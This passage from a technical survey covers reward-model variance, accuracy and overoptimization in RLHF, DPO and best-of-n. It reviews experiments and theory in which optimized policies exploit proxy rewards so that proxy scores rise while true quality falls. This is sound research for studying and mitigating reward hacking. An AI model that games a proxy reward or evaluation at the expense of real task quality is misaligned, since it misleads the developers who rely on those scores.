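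Which reward errors matter depends on what the policy is likely to generate. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. In its experiments, accuracy on training prompts predicted improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with improvement.

The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. If a policy writes A 50% of the time, B 30%, C 10% and D 10%, the compressed scores have a variance of about 0.81. This is about 15,000 times higher than before, although the reward model is the same. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy cannot capture this difference.

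Best-of-n doesn't need variance, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n with any number of samples. This may be one reason Malik and colleagues' benchmark predicted best-of-16 results much better than PPO results.

### Testing variance against accuracy

Comparing variances makes sense only when the rewards are on the same scale. Doubling every score quadruples the variance but doesn't make good responses easier to tell from bad ones. Razin and colleagues therefore sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts from the starting policy, then shifted and scaled each reward so that its 5,000 scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After this, reward variance is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences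 between prompts, which don't help the optimizer choose among responses.

Their main experiment started from Pythia-2.8B, an open language model that they had fine-tuned on 10,000 instruction-following examples. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, to provide the gold reward. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data. They used about 33,000 examples to train reward models and 8,300 to train the policy.

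The researchers trained five proxies on ArmoRM's preferences. The proxies differed in the share of prompts, from none to all, whose training pairs were on-policy, meaning that the starting policy had written both responses. The other prompts kept UltraFeedback's existing responses. A sixth proxy was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept the ranking of responses to each prompt but removed nearly all the variance in scores on that half.

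| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

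The policy was trained with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each response's score with the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. Each prompt had two responses, so each update depended on the gap between two scores. The KL coefficient was 0.05, and the policy was trained three times on each reward, for six epochs each time.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the gold gain. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gold gain, with a correlation of 0.94. Compressed ArmoRM raised gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did.

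In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate rewards also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

The correlations rest on six proxies, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. The five trained proxies rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them cannot show which of the two mattered. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from comparing ArmoRM with its compressed copy, which shows that perfect accuracy isn't enough for fast training. But the researchers built the copy to give almost no signal on half the prompts, and ordinary reward models may rarely be so uneven.

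Replications with the smaller Pythia-1B gave weaker results for gold reward. The table shows correlations with gains after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Accuracy on the policy's responses and gold gain | Variance plus accuracy and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
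| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Variance consistently predicted how fast the proxy reward would rise, but it predicted gold reward much less reliably. In the third experiment, the variances of the five trained proxies all fell between 0.69 and 0.76, a narrow range in which a correlation would be hard to detect.

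*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) points out that under RLOO the spread of scores within each prompt sets the effective step size, so high-variance rewards might do well only because they cause larger updates. The last row reports a replication in which Razin and colleagues divided each reward by its typical spread within prompts, so that all the rewards began with the same average variance. Variance under the original normalization still predicted the proxy gain, which suggests that step size isn't the whole explanation.

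They also tested how the best reward model depends on the policy, using four public reward models and three starting policies. The table gives the increase in gold reward after two epochs.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
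| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model performed best for each policy, though the top two for Pythia-1B were too close to rank. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all three policies. This made it easy to optimize, and its own score rose the most in training. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and it produced the smallest gain in gold reward for two of them.

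All four reward models had lower variance on the instruction-tuned Llama's responses than on those of the other two policies, probably because its responses differed less in quality.

### Preference variance and other uses

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to DPO, which trains on pairs of responses. Preference variance is the variance of the predicted probability that people prefer the first response in a pair, taken over random pairs drawn from the policy. The average probability is always 50%, because either response could come first, so the variance cannot exceed 0.25. In the three-response example, it is about 0.04.

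The paper proves, again using Chebyshev's inequality, that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. It estimates this variance before training, using five responses per prompt and a separate reward model. The bound then needs extra terms for the reward model's errors and for how far the policy has moved since the estimate.

To test whether preference variance identifies useful training data, they trained versions of two language models on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the high-variance half gave the best length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over the random half ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points.

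With UltraFeedback's original preference labels, which come from GPT-4 ratings, training on the top 10% of prompts raised the win rate from 24.2% to 37.0%, while training on the full dataset raised it to 36.4%. The 0.6-point difference is too small to show that the selected data were better, but they gave about the same win rate with a tenth of the prompts.

Selecting prompts in this way may make the reward less faithful to human judgement. If half of people firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer another, the pooled probability is 50%, so the prompt looks uninformative and the selection drops it.

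Developers choose prompts for policy-gradient training for similar reasons. They may leave out tasks that the policy almost always or almost never solves, since nearly all its responses to them get the same score, or they may sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance. For tasks that software cannot check, *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts prompts to the current policy so that its responses differ more in score.

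In safe reinforcement learning, a policy must maximize reward while keeping its average cost, such as damage from collisions, below a limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn the cost from comparisons and add to the cost model's loss a term that rewards variance. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the policy trained without this term had a cost of 24.8 midway through training. With a weight of 0.001 on the term, the midway cost was 18.4, and the final return rose from 20.7 to 23.4. A weight of 0.01 destabilized training, cutting the final return to 6.5 and leaving the cost above the limit.

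The same work shows why ranking trajectories correctly can be inadequate for safety. One accident often leads to others, so a few trajectories have very high costs. A standard Bradley-Terry model can rank trajectories correctly but underestimate these high costs, and therefore the average cost. On the navigation task, a policy trained with such a model reached a true cost of 27.0. Li and colleagues corrected this by training their model to score unsafe trajectories well above the safety threshold.

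### Real and invented variance

Reward variance reflects real preference strength when the gaps between scores match how often people choose each response, as they do for the human rewards in the example. New judgements can also reveal differences a reward model had missed. In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, replacing UltraFeedback pairs with pairs the policy generated doubled the variance and raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, so the added variance came with new information about which of those responses the gold model preferred.

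Rescaling adds no such information. Suppose a reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. These errors account for less than 1% of the variance when added to the human rewards, but 98% when added to the compressed scores. Multiplying the compressed scores by 100 restores the gaps of 1 and 2 between A, B and C, but it also raises the errors' standard deviation to 5, so 98% of the variance is still noise. Razin and colleagues give a similar warning about noise in gradients estimated from samples. In their preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not change the results.

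*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) found that two common reward models for image generation, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give nearly equal scores to images made from the same prompt. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation within each prompt magnifies these differences. Training then optimizes the policy for them, so the proxy reward keeps rising while the images get worse.

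Training labels can also exaggerate the variance of a reward model's scores. If the labels always favor the response with the higher gold score, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening the score gaps between responses it already ranks correctly. The wider gaps make the reward easier to optimize, but they imply stronger preferences than anyone expressed.

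Combining scores from several criteria can hide real differences between responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) had one language model write 16 responses to each prompt and a larger one grade them on several criteria. Among responses to the same prompt, the combined score had an average variance of 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the instruction-following score alone. A response that is strong on one criterion and weak on another can get the same combined score as a response that is average on both.

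A reward can rise steadily during training whether or not differences in reward reflect real differences in quality. *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests. The performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

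## When more optimization lowers true quality

Overoptimization can begin even if the reward model's scores agreed well with human judgments at the start of training, because optimization changes which responses the policy produces.

### The correlation condition

Let η = 1/β, so that a larger η means a weaker KL penalty and harder optimization. The best policy under the penalty is then

π_η = π_ref · exp(η · proxy) / Z.

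A small increase in η raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's mean proxy reward and lowers the probability of those below it. The logarithm of each probability changes at the rate (proxy − mean proxy). Weighting these changes by gold reward shows how fast the mean gold reward changes:

d(mean gold)/dη = E[gold · (proxy − mean proxy)] = Cov(gold, proxy),

where E averages over the responses of the current policy, π_η. A covariance has the same sign as the correlation, so gold reward rises exactly while proxy and gold are positively correlated under the current policy. Putting proxy in place of gold gives the variance of the proxy, which is never negative. The proxy reward therefore keeps rising, at a rate equal to its reward variance, whether or not gold reward rises with it.

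Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove this condition for robots that use a learned reward to search for plans. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for soft best-of-n, which picks one of n samples at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the sample's proxy score.

Suppose that in the three-response example people give C a reward of 0 instead of 2, perhaps because it sounds authoritative but is wrong. The reward model still scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the best policy at several values of β.

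| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Correlation | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 1.12 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 0.27 | −0.57 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.05 | −0.93 | 2.02 |

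At first the policy mostly writes A, and the proxy correctly ranks B above A, so the correlation is positive. As A becomes rare, the main choice is between B and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order, though its scores have not changed. True reward peaks near β = 1.1, and below β = 0.56 the policy is worse than it was before training.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a case where a proxy correlates with true reward under the starting policy, but optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was at the start.

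Near the reference policy, the condition also shows how large the gain will be. For small η, the gain in gold reward is about η · Cov(gold, proxy), and the KL divergence is about η² · Var(proxy) / 2. Eliminating η gives

gain ≈ √2 · ρ · σ · d, with d = √KL,

where ρ is the correlation under the reference policy and σ is the standard deviation of gold reward. Gains grow in proportion to d at first, so researchers usually plot reward against the square root of the KL divergence.

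If proxy and gold scores jointly follow a normal distribution, this formula is exact at every distance. Increasing η shifts the two averages but doesn't change the variances or the correlation, so gold reward never starts to fall. Overoptimization requires a proxy whose errors behave differently at high scores. One example is heavy-tailed errors, where the proxy enormously overrates a few responses.

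Bakshi and Bose checked the formula in simulation. Their planner generates 256 candidate plans by adding noise to the actions of a policy that imitates demonstrations, then weights the plans by the exponential of their learned scores. The predicted initial slope matched the measured one to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings. The correlation between the candidates' learned scores and their true values, which sets this slope, had no relation to the usual checks on held-out data. One reward model for opening a drawer predicted 88% of held-out labels correctly, but its correlation on the planner's candidates was 0.07.

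### Best-of-n

Best-of-n can also overoptimize as n grows. In the example where C is wrong, it returns B with probability 0.9ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ. True reward rises from 0.30 at n = 1 to 0.53 at n = 4, then falls to 0.34 at n = 10 and 0.28 at n = 12. The peak is higher than the 0.38 in the table because, with four samples, the probability of returning A is down to 13% while the probability of returning C is still only 34%.

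Khalaf and colleagues compare this decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy equal to the true reward for all but the 5% of responses with the highest proxy scores. Among those, true reward fell as the proxy rose. At n = 50, 92% of batches contain at least one of these responses, and from about that point a well-tuned soft best-of-n earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

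They also state a theorem that true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. This holds if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy score increases, but not for every reward. Suppose four responses, from lowest to highest proxy score, have true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.45, 0.0499 and 0.0001. Average true reward under best-of-n then rises from 0.45 at n = 1 to 0.75 at n = 4, falls to 0.02 at n = 100, and rises to almost 1 at n = 100,000.

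The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from ranking all possible responses by proxy score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the reference policy's samples fall evenly along it. The best of n samples then has probability density n · u^(n−1) at rank u. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. Since E[log u] = −1/n, the result is

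log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a language model can write the same response more than once. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-response example, the true divergence for best-of-3 is 0.32 nats, and the formula gives 0.43.

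The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. At n = 1,000, this bound guarantees accuracy only if every response has a probability far below one in two million. Long answers usually meet this requirement, but one-word answers may not.

### The curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how gold reward rises and falls. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of their gold model's labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

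best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

As before, d is √KL, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it.

Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, but the correlation condition implies a finite slope, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the formula to hold there.

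The best-of-n formula was chosen using results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies were safer to optimize. The constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and b fell as proxies grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every size, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance at predicting labels. Repeating the same data made little difference. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, training on them four times gave 0.684, and training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

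Policy size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Changes that don't affect reward, such as rephrasing an answer, also add to the divergence, so the same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimization under different methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. In their tests, adding the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

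"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold reward mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, because normally distributed noise in the proxy slows the rise of gold reward but cannot reverse it. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

The smooth curves are averages, and results for a single prompt can look quite different. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy chose the right answer, a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it chose a wrong answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer.

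### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, that use different loss functions. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

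As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. With weak KL constraints, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, whose loss penalizes preference gaps that are too wide as well as too narrow. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these results don't favor either one.

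DPO is known to make responses longer, because people often choose the longer response in preference datasets. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model again with a length penalty. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the win rate still fell at high divergence, and may even have fallen more than without the penalty. This suggests that length is only one of the features that these methods exploit.

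They trace the problem to the loss function, which leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose people in the three-response example choose A and B equally often and nobody compares either with C. DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio of A to B has changed from its reference value, so it is lowest whenever A remains twice as likely as B. The reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 meet this condition, but so do 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, which would have the policy answer C nearly every time.

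Rafailov and colleagues confirmed that training can drift this way. They trained a small network on a single comparison between two short sequences of actions. All three methods lowered the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences absent from the data. With language models, the training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate poorly, so developers could not have used either one to find where the win rate peaked.

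### How much optimization a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how their curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and the most that any policy can gain over the reference policy is

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

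Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. p represents how much comparisons on one prompt help with another.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller result. One bound uses only the KL budget. The reference policy picks responses without regard to their rewards, so those rewards are normally distributed around the mean. A standard inequality from information theory then implies that a policy K nats from the reference policy can raise the average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Setting ρ = 1 in the earlier formula shows that a perfect proxy with normally distributed scores reaches this limit.

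The other bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gives only the average reward. At best, a policy chooses the top response among about 2pM random draws. If rewards are normally distributed, its expected advantage over the mean is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

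Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and pM are large, even with noisy labels. Their datasets consist of comparisons between every pair in a small group of responses, which reveal the group's ranking.

They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, increasing by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization without raising the limit on the gain. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1 when n is large, so n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule doesn't determine the absolute size of the budget, because nobody knows p for a real dataset.

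The bound levels off at large K but never falls, because it describes the best possible use of the data. Real proxies also score responses about which the comparisons provide little information, and a policy optimized for those scores can lose its earlier gains.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by their 70-billion-parameter gold model. Each training prompt supplied 300 pairs, so larger datasets covered more prompts. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached as n increased.

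The table shows how well four functions of M fitted these peaks for the smallest proxy. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit. The noisy labels are the randomly drawn ones, and 33.6% of the 300,000 differed from the gold model's ranking.

| Function fitted to the peak gold reward | R², noiseless labels | R², noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
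| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For this proxy, they don't distinguish √log M from log M, which fits very slightly better with noisy labels. The two functions have almost the same shape over this range, where √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6. Statistical tests did favor √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The fits were about as good when Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the optimum under a KL penalty. The fits were also good even though gold rewards were not quite normally distributed; on four prompts the researchers examined, low scores extended further from the average than high ones.

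Either function implies very slow progress. When the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √log M grows only about 1.4 times. Doubling its value at 600 would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. Developers who want much more from optimization will probably need better comparisons, or a reward model that generalizes further from each one, more than a larger dataset of the same kind.

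These fits describe the peak's height but not its location, so the advice on the KL budget rests mainly on the theory. The experiments also use no human labels and never train a policy. Best-of-n and reweighting only choose among responses the reference policy already produces, whereas training can lead a policy to produce responses it would almost never have produced before.

### Human labels, trained policies and fresh comparisons

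Bakshi and Bose provide some evidence from human labels, though in robot control. One author compared 300 pairs of video clips of a simulated arm opening a drawer, without being told which was better. The resulting reward model agreed with 97% of held-out labels, the highest agreement of any they trained. The planner's starting policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, but when the planner searched hard for plans that the reward model scored highly, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

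The labeler had called 55 of the 300 pairs too close to decide. When the researchers replaced the labels with the true order of all 300 pairs, the planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random. But the planner never opened the drawer when they used the true order of only the 245 pairs that the labeler had decided. The close pairs evidently contained information that the planner needed, and its absence could not be detected from accuracy on clear cases.

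More data sometimes solved the problem. On the drawer task, harder search lowered the return from 707 to 504 with 500 synthetic labels, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. The initial slope of true return against d grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels and became positive at about 1,200. On a plate-sliding task, harder search still lowered the return from 977 to 319 with 2,000 labels. On a window-opening task, search helped with every amount of data. The reward models were small and the tasks simple, so these thresholds are weak evidence about language models.

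*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* trained a language model (the policy) in full, using a reward model that reasons before it gives a verdict. Each had 4 billion parameters. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. This doesn't establish that people would have noticed a decline.

Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to work out the effect of covering a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is b · d · log k higher than with a single stage. Going from one stage to three adds about 1.1 · b · d, and going from three to nine adds the same amount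 again. Retraining doesn't recover the reward lost to random noise, which the constant a captures.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization decreased with each round of retraining, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimization never disappeared. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the policy could improve.

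Overoptimization depends on the kind of feedback as well as how recent it is. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly retrained proxies to imitate a stronger "expert" model. When a proxy imitated only the expert's numerical scores, each update corrected it, but the policy overoptimized it again within 200 training steps. Proxies that also imitated the expert's written feedback were much harder to overoptimize under the same optimization pressure.

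## Regularizing the reward model while it is trained

Collecting new comparisons is expensive, so developers also try to make each reward model harder to exploit. One way is to add terms to its training loss. Training on the logistic loss alone can keep widening the gaps between scores.

### Penalties on scores, labels and margins

The table shows how common changes to the loss affect one pair of responses, A and B. The scores of the preferred and rejected responses are r₊ and r₋, and g is the gap r₊ − r₋. The last two columns give the gap between B and A that minimizes the average loss when 73% of labelers choose B, as in the three-response example, and when all of them do. Both columns are for a reward model that can give each response any score.

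| Change | Loss for one comparison | Gap if 73% choose B | Gap if all choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −log σ(g) | 1.00 | no limit |
| Score penalty, λ = 0.05 | −log σ(g) + λ(r₊² + r₋²) | 0.80 | 2.13 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | −(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g) | 0.78 | 2.20 |
| Margin, m = 1 | −log σ(g − m) | 1.65 | no limit |
| Scaling, equal weights w | −w log σ(g) | 1.00 | no limit |
| Pair centring | −log σ(g) + λ(r₊ + r₋)² | 1.00 | no limit |

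The score penalty is called an L2 penalty because it squares the scores. It keeps the gaps between scores finite, as does label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with probability ε. Both methods preserve the order of A and B but understate the preference for B, putting it at about 69% instead of 73%. Label smoothing suits labels that overstate agreement, such as those that always favor the response with the higher gold score. Ordinary human labels already contain disagreement, so smoothing them counts it twice.

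Engineers can also apply an L2 penalty to the model's weights. The penalty shrinks the weights most for features on which the comparisons give little evidence, so it can change the order of responses as well as the strength of preferences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a variant that pulls each scoring head in an ensemble toward its random starting weights.

A margin has the opposite effect. It requires the preferred response to score at least m higher than the other, which here turns a 73% preference into an implied 84%. Some datasets record how strongly each labeler preferred a response, and engineers can use these grades as margins. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) shows that a correct ranking can then incur as much loss as a wrong one. If a reward model ranks a strong preference (m = 3) correctly with a gap of 1, its loss is 2.13, the same as when it ranks a slight preference (m = 1)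 wrongly by 1 point. Such high losses can push the model away from predictions that were already correct.

The same paper's alternative multiplies the loss by the grade. The two losses are then 0.94 and 1.31, so the wrong prediction gets the larger loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted this scaled loss, citing the earlier finding that it worked better than the plain and margin versions. Scaling can reverse the order of two responses when labelers' grades differ. If 73% of labelers slightly prefer B (weight 1) and 27% strongly prefer A (weight 3), A scores slightly higher.

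Margins and smoothing have had mixed results. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models from Mistral 7B on 40,000 comparisons. A margin lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 68.2% to 62.8%, while smoothing raised it to 72.1%. With 400,000 comparisons, the margin still lowered accuracy, from 76.3% to 74.5%, and smoothing made no difference. However, the margin made the reward model somewhat more robust under best-of-n, so its effect on benchmark accuracy poorly predicted its effect on optimization.

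Pair centring fixes the zero point of the scores, which comparisons leave undetermined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) uses it because taking the minimum or median of several reward models' scores is meaningless if each model has a different zero point for the same prompt. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses it to make scores comparable across prompts. In its example, the responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and those to another score 1 and 0. Centring turns both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

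If each prompt has only one pair, centring can shift both scores without changing the gap. With more responses per prompt, it also shrinks the gaps. When labelers compare A, B and C in all three pairs, the two scores in every pair can sum to zero only if all three scores are zero. With λ = 0.1, gaps of 1 between neighboring responses fall to 0.70. Centring therefore preserves the gaps in many datasets, but not in those built from rankings, like that of Ouyang and colleagues.

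Centring isn't always worth including in training. *BaseReward* (2025), which develops a reward model for images and text, tested centring penalties with weights from 0 to 0.1 and chose to use no regularization loss as its default.

### Restraining hidden states

A reward model usually computes its score by multiplying a weight vector by the hidden state, the list of numbers the language model produces just before its output layer. The score therefore depends on both the hidden state's direction and its size, or norm. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee et al., 2025) attributes overoptimization to norms that vary too widely. Training can widen the gaps between scores by enlarging hidden states, and an unfamiliar response may then get an extreme score because its hidden state is large.

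Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds

λ · (mean score in the batch)²

to the loss. Taken literally, this penalty would allow scores of 100 and −100, which average zero. The gradient in Hong and colleagues' analysis fits a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores, which does shrink extreme values. The difference matters for faithfulness, because the first penalty mainly moves the zero point while the second also weakens strong preferences.

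Hong and colleagues tested the method by comparing reward models with a gold model on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models. A plain reward model's rank correlation with the gold model was 0.705 when only the prompts were new, and fell to 0.587 when the language models were new too. Sum-to-zero regularization gave the best agreement in all four combinations. Removing norms from the score altogether gave worse agreement than the plain loss in all four, which suggests that norms carry useful information.

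The method also helped in policy training. The gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the regularized one.

Results with an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench are less clear. A comparison in this benchmark counts as hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, easy if the correct answer does, and normal if the styles match.

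| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Accuracy rose on hard comparisons but fell on easy ones and fell slightly on normal ones, where style gives no clue. This pattern suggests that the regularized model relied less on style without getting better at recognizing correct content. Hong and colleagues emphasize the gain on hard comparisons and interpret it as better detection of subtle differences.

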